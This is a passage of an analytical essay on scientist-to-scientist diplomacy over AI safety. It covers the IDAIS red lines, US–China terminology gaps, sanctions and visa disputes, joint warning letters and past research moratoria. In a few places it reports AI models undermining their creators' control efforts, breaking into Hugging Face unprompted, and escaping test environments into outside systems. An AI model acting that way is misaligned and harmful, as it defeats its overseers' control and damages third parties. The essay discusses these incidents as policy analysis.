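- **Deception:** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The wording of each line affects what counts as crossing it. A model that could launch a damaging cyberattack would cross the line on cyberattacks even if it never launched one. The line on power-seeking applies to what a system does, and someone has to decide what "unduly" means. Companies that want AI to automate AI research could say they respect the line on improvement as long as a person approves each new model. OpenAI's models did something the Beijing signers had feared when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, but whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks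 depends on how much harm counts as serious.

The Beijing scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic, which is encouraging, but expressing enthusiasm did not require them to commit to anything.

The Venice meeting considered how to enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called AI safety a "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country whether or not it paid for it. The statement asked developers to show that their systems were safe. It also called for independent audits, international bodies that could coordinate in an emergency, and research into verification so that states could check one another's claims. Scientists from competing American and Chinese companies signed it, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie,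 chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

In Shanghai the scientists had more evidence, and they wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This behaviour is close to the deception they had drawn a red line against sixteen months earlier. They asked governments to require safety testing before and after release, and called for systems that are safe by design. They also wanted the red lines to be verifiable, with an international body to coordinate standards.

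The organisers' lists of attendees and signers differ. They name Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among those who attended. Bengio signed the statement, but they don't name him as an attendee. Zhou attended but isn't listed as a signer, although two researchers from his laboratory are. For Venice, the organisers likewise name Ya-Qin Zhang as a participant but not as a signer. Using these lists to show who supports what therefore requires checking both attendance and signatures.

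The London meeting's statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in both languages, shifted the focus to criminals, terrorists and other people outside governments. The signers predicted that within a year such people, even those with very little capacity of their own, would have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They said some damage was likely because preparation had fallen behind.

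This was a sensible subject for rivals because neither Washington nor Beijing wants a gang to shut down its hospitals, and each can work against that without giving up any advantage over the other. The demands were also more practical than before. The signers wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put this into a legal compact. They wanted companies to give trusted defenders early access to new models so that the defenders could repair weaknesses. For biology, they wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and supervision modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

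But the London text does less to address loss of control, which it mentions once, near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. It doesn't contain the words "red line". It asks the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models and doesn't repeat the call for an international body. The scientists may have decided to start with what governments would accept. If so, they have put off the harder problem of getting two rivals to limit their own most capable systems.

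Nobody on the first four lists of signers is identified as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The scientists who attended could represent a large part of academic AI, but most of the people who run the biggest training projects weren't among them.

### Whether "control" means the same thing in both languages

Scientists can sign the same statement and still understand it differently, especially when they read it in different languages. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have produced a shared glossary of AI terms, and the two versions of the London statement show why one is needed.

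The English footnote describes non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacker working secretly for an intelligence service would fit the English description but arguably not the Chinese one. Such cases could be the most disputed under an agreement to prevent attacks by non-state actors.

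The numbers differ too. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is almost certainly a translation error, but it would be embarrassing in a treaty.

"Control" is harder, because both languages use the term in several senses. In English, people lose control *over* an AI system, which raises the question of who had it. The Chinese text uses *shikong*, an everyday word for something going out of control, such as a skidding car. The word suits an AI system that escapes or resists, but is less suited to the passive handover of control that the Singapore Consensus also describes.

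Chinese policy documents also often call for technology to be *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable", which usually means that China can make and run it without relying on foreigners. The English version of the London statement calls for "domestic" capacity to test AI, and the Chinese version uses *zizhu*, the first half of that phrase. China also requires AI companies to keep chatbots' political content within limits, so an official who wants AI to be controllable may be thinking of censorship, reducing reliance on foreign suppliers, or keeping AI under human control. *Anquan*, the usual word for "safety" in "AI safety", also means "security".

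Even so, leading scientists on both sides seem to mean much the same thing when they discuss the technical danger. The Chinese heading of the Shanghai statement refers to the alignment and "human control" of advanced AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the same month, Zheng Nanning warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. Anthropic has warned of the same scenario. The risk of misunderstanding is greater later, when officials who weren't at the meetings read the text. An organiser can reduce that risk by writing "people can shut the system down" instead of "the system is controllable", if that is what the signers mean.

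### How independent the Chinese scientists are

In 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in international work on AI safety. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, giving foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. That July it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

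Several Chinese participants in IDAIS have official ties, which raises the old question about Soviet delegates. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai and has been a leading figure in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Two of the Shanghai signers work for the government's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. American sceptics can reasonably suspect that Beijing uses such meetings to encourage restraint in American companies while Chinese companies carry on.

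The suspicion is hard to disprove, but if Chinese scientists were only performing for foreigners, they would say less about the danger at home. Zheng warned about loss of control in Shanghai, three months after briefing the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. Tsinghua's institute published the whole London statement in Chinese, including the sentence that gives the US and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. This doesn't show that the scientists could oppose their government on something it cared about. Evidence of that would be something like Sagdeev's studies, in which insiders advised against a major project. Any advice of that kind that AI scientists have given Beijing has been private.

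Official ties also give scientists access to political leaders, as they did for Pugwash. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that during the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton and other experts met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary.

### Sanctions and visas

Most contact between scientists happens at ordinary conferences, where people meet because they work on the same problem. NeurIPS is one of the most important annual conferences in AI. In March 2026 it nearly lost much of its Chinese community because of a link in a handbook.

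The foundation that runs NeurIPS is under US jurisdiction, so it has to obey US sanctions. On 23 March it published rules for authors that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool. The tool covered many more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude. The Chinese companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

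On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded by urging Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and stop submitting papers. Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) reported that the federation also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped paying for scholars to attend. It added in its *Statement* (2026) that researchers applying for its projects could no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that the association accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

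Researchers elsewhere also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, refused to review papers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes others who thought the foundation should leave the United States.

NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers and saying it had never meant to go beyond its legal duties (NeurIPS, 2026). It also replaced the link. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the intended restriction covered only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. In its current handbook, NeurIPS has cut the eligibility section to one line referring readers to US State Department guidelines.

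The Wire China reported in April that the fallout was continuing despite the apology, and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. But Chinese institutions are still taking part. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, and Liu Tie-Yan of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) says he will be the first scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk in the main programme.

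The dispute shows that anyone arranging joint work on AI safety needs to know which US list a "sanctioned" institution is on before publishing any rules, because the lists have very different legal effects. The legal risk also depends on the kind of collaboration. Caixin Global notes that in 2004 the US Treasury allowed ordinary peer review and copyediting for sanctioned parties, but warned that co-authoring or substantially rewriting a paper with them might be a prohibited service.

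Visa refusals also exclude people, but attract less attention. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) describes a big AI conference in Bremen in August, where authors from China submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total. China also had the most registrations, 669, two more than Germany, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls. An Bo, a senior organiser, put much of this down to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants.

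The same conference gives a reason to doubt that Chinese scientific societies can easily keep researchers away from foreign meetings. The China Computer Federation had recently lowered its rating of the conference from A to B, which matters for promotion at Chinese universities, but Chinese researchers still sent papers. A lower rating is much milder than a boycott. Still, foreign consular staff seem to have done more than the federation to keep Chinese scientists from attending in Bremen.

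NeurIPS is meeting in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta this year, which may help people who can get into one country but not another. IJCAI's organisers are considering special arrangements for Chinese participants in Kyoto in 2027. Online talks could include some of those who still can't attend, but people are less likely to say something risky on a video call that anyone could record.

### Getting heard in Washington

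Two of the five IDAIS meetings took place in China, two in Britain and one in Italy. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials directly after their discussions. In Venice, they met policymakers and other experts, including former Irish president Mary Robinson. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings describe no comparable session with American officials.

The current US government has shown limited interest in international talks of this kind. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a meeting for which organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised helping countries build their own AI capacity. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

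In one attempt to reach American politicians directly, American and Chinese scholars took part in an event in Congress on AI in April 2026. Lawmakers and their staff could hear from Chinese researchers themselves, rather than through a diplomat or an American company. However, Evangelista's point about the American system applies here, because it is easy to be heard in Congress, but being heard once rarely changes policy.

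Official US–China talks on AI make unofficial ones more useful, because government negotiators need ideas that someone has already tested with the other side. But somebody has to take those ideas to the negotiators. Pugwash had Western participants who advised their governments, while the Americans on the first four IDAIS lists are mostly professors and heads of non-profit groups. If Adler is right that an American administration had to accept arms control before the idea could spread, those scientists need allies inside the US government more than they need another joint statement. Holding the next dialogue in Washington might help them find some, if the Chinese scientists could get visas.

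## Issuing a joint warning

Scientists who can't get the right officials to listen in private can publish a joint warning, a statement of danger that many scientists sign. Its organisers have to decide how much to ask for, who may sign, whom to address and whether to set a deadline. AI scientists have issued at least six prominent warnings since May 2023. The best precedent for them is a statement about nuclear war that eleven people signed in 1955.

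### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a talk on BBC radio about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. About seven million people heard it, according to Nickerson's *Taking a Stand* (2013). The physicist Max Born then wrote to Russell to suggest a statement by Nobel laureates. He added that the talk was only a general warning, and that physicists would have "to make more positive suggestions".

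Russell cared most about who signed. He wanted both communists and anti-communists, so that neither side could dismiss the warning as the other's propaganda. According to Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement* (2001), he sent a draft to Albert Einstein and seventeen other scientists in April 1955. To win over communists, he had added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, although he disapproved of that policy himself. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* notes that he also knew others would be more willing to sign something Einstein had endorsed.

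Einstein signed the manifesto before he died on 18 April 1955. After his death, nobody could change the text without removing his name. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, still kept asking for changes until the night before publication, so Russell added footnotes instead. Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) includes two notes recording Joliot-Curie's wishes and a third recording that the American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any disarmament to be balanced.

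The list was still less balanced than Russell had hoped. He had invited a Soviet physicist, a Chinese geologist and an Indian physicist, and none of them signed. The only signer from a communist country was Leopold Infeld of Poland. Born and the chemist Otto Hahn organised a similar appeal, the Mainau Declaration, and released it six days after Russell's. They chose only scientists with a Western outlook as its eighteen sponsors. This suited people who didn't want their names beside those of communists, but it meant the declaration couldn't show that the two sides agreed.

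Russell read out the Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, the youngest signer, recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998) that Russell first booked a small room, but so many journalists wanted to come that he needed the largest hall in the building. The signers urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. They proposed no treaty and set no deadline, so a government could accept the whole resolution without changing its policies. One scientist who declined to sign pointed out that American and Soviet leaders had already declared that they hated war.

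The signers also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, which scientists could do without waiting for a government. Nickerson credits this request to Joliot-Curie, and says Russell wasn't keen on it at first. Within days the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a meeting. Russell's group planned to hold it in India, but cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The first Pugwash conference didn't take place until July 1957.

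Even this result wasn't entirely due to the Manifesto. Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) says that by 1955 he and the American editor Eugene Rabinowitch had already worked out an agenda for a conference with Soviet scientists, and that the Pugwash participants used it. The Manifesto probably brought money and publicity to a plan that already existed. Even if Pugwash played "a crucial role" in the 1963 test ban treaty, as McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* says, that would be due more to six years of meetings than to the Manifesto.

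### How much to ask for

A joint warning loses some signatures with each demand it adds. Suppose each of 1,000 scientists has an 80 percent chance of accepting any given demand, regardless of which others they accept. About 800 would sign a text with one demand, 328 with five, and 107 with ten. In reality, people who accept one demand are more likely to accept the next, so the losses would be smaller.

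The extinction statement of May 2023 said in 22 words that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, kept it short so that people who disagreed about other things could sign. More than 350 people had signed when it was released, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An open letter two months earlier had called for a pause in training, but the statement didn't call for any specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a bigger model.

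A year later 25 experts published a far more detailed set of demands in the journal *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises them. The experts wanted governments to:

- set up expert oversight bodies and fund them properly (the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, against $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration)
- require rigorous risk assessments, with enforceable consequences
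- make companies show that their systems can't cause harm, as aircraft makers do
- prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities
- be ready to license the most capable future systems and halt their development if necessary

An official could turn much of this into a bill, but the company heads who signed in 2023 would probably not accept all of it.

A single demand can also be too vague to act on. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines but left them to choose which ones. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how governments could first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without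 permission is fairly easy to define, because copying is an identifiable act. A ban on seeking power is much harder to define, because it's unclear whether an AI system would break it by obtaining more computing power to finish a legitimate task.

In July, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) calls this request "vague". The request is vague about the tools, but it clearly does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which allowed people with quite different hopes to sign. Like Russell's footnotes, the personal comments below the statement let signers record their individual views. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world must coordinate to slow the race down,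 while Ilya Sutskever warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The same month, Nobel laureates and other experts met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) says the organisation helped to arrange the meeting. The participants' declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), ends by quoting the Manifesto. It makes many demands, including ways to slow frontier AI development together, the elimination of nuclear weapons and better education for young people. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems but doesn't define "reckless", so a government could support the treaty and still claim that its own use of AI wasn't reckless. The declaration is much clearer in demanding that no automated system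 make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that nobody start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it.

### Who may sign

Russell told Einstein that he wanted only scientists to sign. He thought they had a special responsibility for the danger, and that including other people would make it harder to stay out of politics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, included non-scientists in its October 2025 statement. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signers, including Hinton and Bengio but also the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon,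 Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician Grimes.

Critics say that names like these blur the difference between fame and expertise, and they have a point. Prince Harry's signature is not evidence of whether engineers can make superintelligence safe. But the demand was also about public support, and a list that includes both Bannon and Fry is useful evidence that the worry isn't confined to one political camp.

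The Russell–Einstein Manifesto also relied on its signers' fame. Einstein had not worked on the atomic bomb. Rotblat was the only signer who had, so Russell asked him to chair the press conference in case journalists had technical questions. Famous signers can get a warning into the newspapers, as long as someone who knows the subject is there to answer questions.

*Pacing the Frontier* has a much stronger claim to expertise. By its latest count, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Shane Legg, who has a similar role at Google DeepMind. Few of these companies' senior scientists had signed the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But the first twenty signatories listed on *Pacing the Frontier* all work for Western companies. Russell would probably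 have asked some Chinese chief scientists first, especially for a statement about an international effort.

Other warnings have done better in this respect. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University helped write the *Science* paper. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported that some signers of the red lines call work or used to work for companies including Baidu, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

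Organisers also have to verify the signatures. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each one by email or in person, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This is tedious with hundreds of names, but one forgery would give critics an easy way to discredit the rest.

### Whom to address, and by when

A warning can fail even when it reaches the right person. In June 1945, scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago sent the US secretary of war a report urging the government not to use it on civilians. They could hardly have chosen a better recipient, but the government dropped the bombs two months later.

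The extinction statement of 2023 was not addressed to anyone in particular. The *Science* paper addressed governments and came out on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI safety summit in Seoul. At the summit, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify levels of risk that frontier AI must not exceed without effective safeguards, and companies made voluntary safety commitments. The paper probably had little effect on what governments agreed, because diplomats usually settle such texts well in advance. Publishing the day before a summit can attract reporters already writing about it, but to affect the agreement, scientists would need to get their demands to the negotiators months earlier.

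*Pacing the Frontier* addressed only the United States government, a sensible choice because Washington has authority over most of the companies the signers work for. The response so far has been discouraging. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had suggested in his comment that companies start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The signers include enough senior people to begin that work themselves.

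The red lines call is the only one of the six with a calendar deadline, as its signers wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The red lines call may have helped spread the idea, although the scientists who met in Beijing had already drawn red lines in March 2024. In late November the UN secretary-general urged countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*), which would be almost a year after the signers' deadline. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline, which is now less than four weeks away.

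A deadline makes it easy to see whether governments have acted, but if they miss it and nothing happens to them, they learn that they can ignore the next one. Conditions work better than dates when people disagree about how fast AI will advance. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science*, proposes strict requirements that would apply once AI reached certain abilities and would relax if progress slowed. Someone who expects those abilities in 2080 can accept such rules as easily as someone who expects them in 2028, because the sceptic thinks the rules will make no difference for decades. The superintelligence statement also sets a condition, scientific consensus, instead of a date, but its signers didn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached one.

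### What the October 2026 letter did differently

Experts disagreed about why AI models had broken out of test environments and into other people's systems in 2026. Some thought the incidents showed that developers couldn't reliably predict what their models would do. Others blamed careless security and thought ordinary precautions would have prevented the incidents.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) sets out both views of the incidents without taking sides, and asks for measures that people on either side could support. It asks organisations working with models capable of hacking to first disconnect those models from the internet. It also asks governments and experts to create an international body that would set standards for containing AI and keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report their failures to this body, and the reports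 would eventually become public.

People who blame poor security and people who worry about AI systems with goals of their own have equally good reason to want better barriers, because a model that can't reach the internet can do less damage whatever its goals. Reporting failures would also help both sides, and enough reports might make it clearer which side was right.

The extinction statement attracted a broad group by naming a danger without proposing a response. The October letter was fairly specific about what to do but left open what had caused the incidents, and this combination attracted 420 scientists. Many of its signers are professors of computer security, who know a lot about containment and might not have signed a letter about extinction. An organiser can avoid much of the trade-off between short texts and useful ones by finding a measure that people want for different reasons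 and not requiring them to agree on the reasons.

The method only works where such a measure exists. It wouldn't produce a joint call to stop training larger models, because someone who blames weak barriers would want stronger barriers instead. Some people also don't sign a letter even when it allows for their view. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, didn't sign, although he blames the incidents mainly on engineering failures.

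Governments may not think they need the proposed body. Four days before the letter came out, the EU's technology chief said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The letter sets no deadline, and because its signers come from 34 countries, no government is the obvious choice to take it up. Companies can disconnect their models without waiting for anyone, so the first way to judge whether the letter worked is to check whether they have done so.

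### What came of the warnings

| Warning | Main request | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | Governments should settle disputes without war; scientists should meet | 11 people, mostly Nobel laureates | The first Pugwash conference, two years later |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | More than 350 at launch | Probably made the worry easier to voice; no policy clearly traceable to it |
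| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Funded oversight, mandatory assessments, power to halt development | 25 experts | Commitments at Seoul, probably settled beforehand |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 50 organisations | Similar calls from the UN; no agreement yet |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | More than 1,500 in early coverage | No ban |
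| Rome declaration, July 2026 | A treaty on AI in nuclear command; ways to slow AI development together | Over a dozen Nobel laureates | Nothing clearly traceable yet |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI development | 1,386 company employees | A voluntary White House accord, which may be unrelated |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Disconnect hacking-capable models; create an international body | 420 scientists | Nothing clearly traceable yet |

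The figure for Rome is the number of laureates who signed at the ceremony, as reported in Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026). More than 200 participants supported the text, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026).

This is a thin record. It is too early to judge the warnings from 2026, since the Manifesto took two years to lead to a meeting. A letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the events that prompted it. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* just after AI models had broken into real systems, and governments would have paid more attention to AI safety that summer even without the letter.

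### Whether letters are worth signing

In 1955, Western scientists who joined Soviet colleagues in talking about peace risked being called communists, which made their signatures more convincing. A common complaint about joint warnings is that signers risk little. Ordinary Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 probably risked nothing, because the company's chief executive and several of his co-founders signed it too. Perhaps a few felt it would look odd not to sign.

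Repetition is another problem. By October 2025 BetaKit was calling the superintelligence statement "yet another open letter". Hinton has signed at least four of the six AI statements, and a minister who ignored the first three won't learn much from seeing his name on the fourth. The physicist Niels Bohr raised a similar objection in 1955, when he asked Russell what "relevant new information" a declaration could contain. The objection applies less to the two most recent AI statements, because *Pacing the Frontier* brought in people who build frontier systems, and the October letter brought in security researchers and discussed real incidents.

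Pugwash spent most of its effort on private talks, though it issued further public declarations now and then. When its founders asked American and British scientists what kind of meetings they wanted, only a few chose large ones that would issue resolutions to the world. Most preferred smaller meetings to clarify their own thinking or to influence governments.

The best argument for letters is that signers learn who else shares their concern. The organisers of the extinction statement wanted to make it easier to voice concern and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, according to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Schulman gave much the same reason as the organisers for signing three years later.

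Suppose the chief scientists of two rival companies would both like to slow down, but only if the other did too. They might learn from an anonymous survey that most researchers are worried, but not what the other thinks or whether the other knows about their own worry. If both sign the same public letter, they know where they agree, and each can raise it without guessing how the other will react. Signatures from celebrities or additional professors don't give them this knowledge, so a few names from competing companies matter much more.

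But the signers only learn what the others have committed to in the letter. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI now know that they both want tools for pacing AI development, but they can't learn from the statement whether or when either would use them. None of the six AI statements includes a promise by the signers to do anything themselves. In a bolder letter, each chief scientist could promise to recommend a particular limit on training if their counterparts at named rival companies promised the same. Far fewer people would sign it, but a dozen of the right ones would be enough to start negotiating.

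## Agreeing to hold back dangerous research

Scientists have sometimes gone further than signing a letter and agreed to stop some of their own work, or at least to keep quiet about it. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of research, for a set time or until some condition is met. Physicists and biologists have tried some form of restraint in at least five well-known cases. The best-known attempt in AI is a March 2023 letter, but no laboratory complied with it.

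### Fission papers, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom could split when a neutron hit it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart pieced this story together from letters and interviews.

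Fermi gave way to the majority in March and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. Szilard's friends then contacted other laboratories. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work. Authors would still send their papers to journals, which would delay printing but record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would get copies.

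The plan depended on Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, and on 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this decision to one letter that had already appeared in *Physical Review*. Weart found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared losing funding for nuclear power research if someone else published first, and they had read a news release that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced their result.

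The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but only to say that a cable might follow, and for weeks none did. Fermi's letter, written two days after Szilard's, didn't mention secrecy. The French also assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing them, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

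The American halt had lasted about three weeks. The French published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the US National Research Council, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate the others to a few people. Authors whose papers were held back could publish later, with the original date and a note acknowledging their public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission. The government took no part. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but German troops were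 now overrunning France.

Some of what the physicists held back that year was very valuable. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and keep the chain reaction going. He kept this quiet only because a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and chose a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, judged in *New report* (2015) that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

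Breit's promise about credit seems to have been kept. In early 1941, *Physical Review* received two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which it printed in 1946 (APS News, 2024). Two of the discoverers, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. By then, official wartime secrecy had long since replaced the scientists' own arrangement. But the lack of publications also revealed information. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

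### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other gave them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Several of the signers did such research, and Berg had already shelved one of his own experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

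The halt lasted about seven months, and no violation came to light. It ended in February 1975, when scientists, policymakers and journalists met at Asilomar in California. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting contentious and grueling. The meeting replaced the halt with rules that allowed most experiments under precautions matched to the estimated danger.

There were two kinds of precaution. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The conference described four levels:

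- **Minimal risk:** ordinary good practice, such as lab coats and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** restricted access, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and safety cabinets for anything that might make a spray.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, safety cabinets for transfers, and air pressure kept below that outside so that air flows inwards.
- **High risk:** airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of all air and waste leaving the building.

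Biological containment keeps escaped organisms from surviving long. *Summary Statement* (Berg et al.) describes two such barriers, which are bacteria that can't survive in nature and DNA carriers that can't spread beyond specific hosts. Work with DNA from warm-blooded animals needed moderate physical containment as well as weakened bacteria, while work with DNA from cold-blooded animals could be done in a low-risk laboratory. The conference also ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

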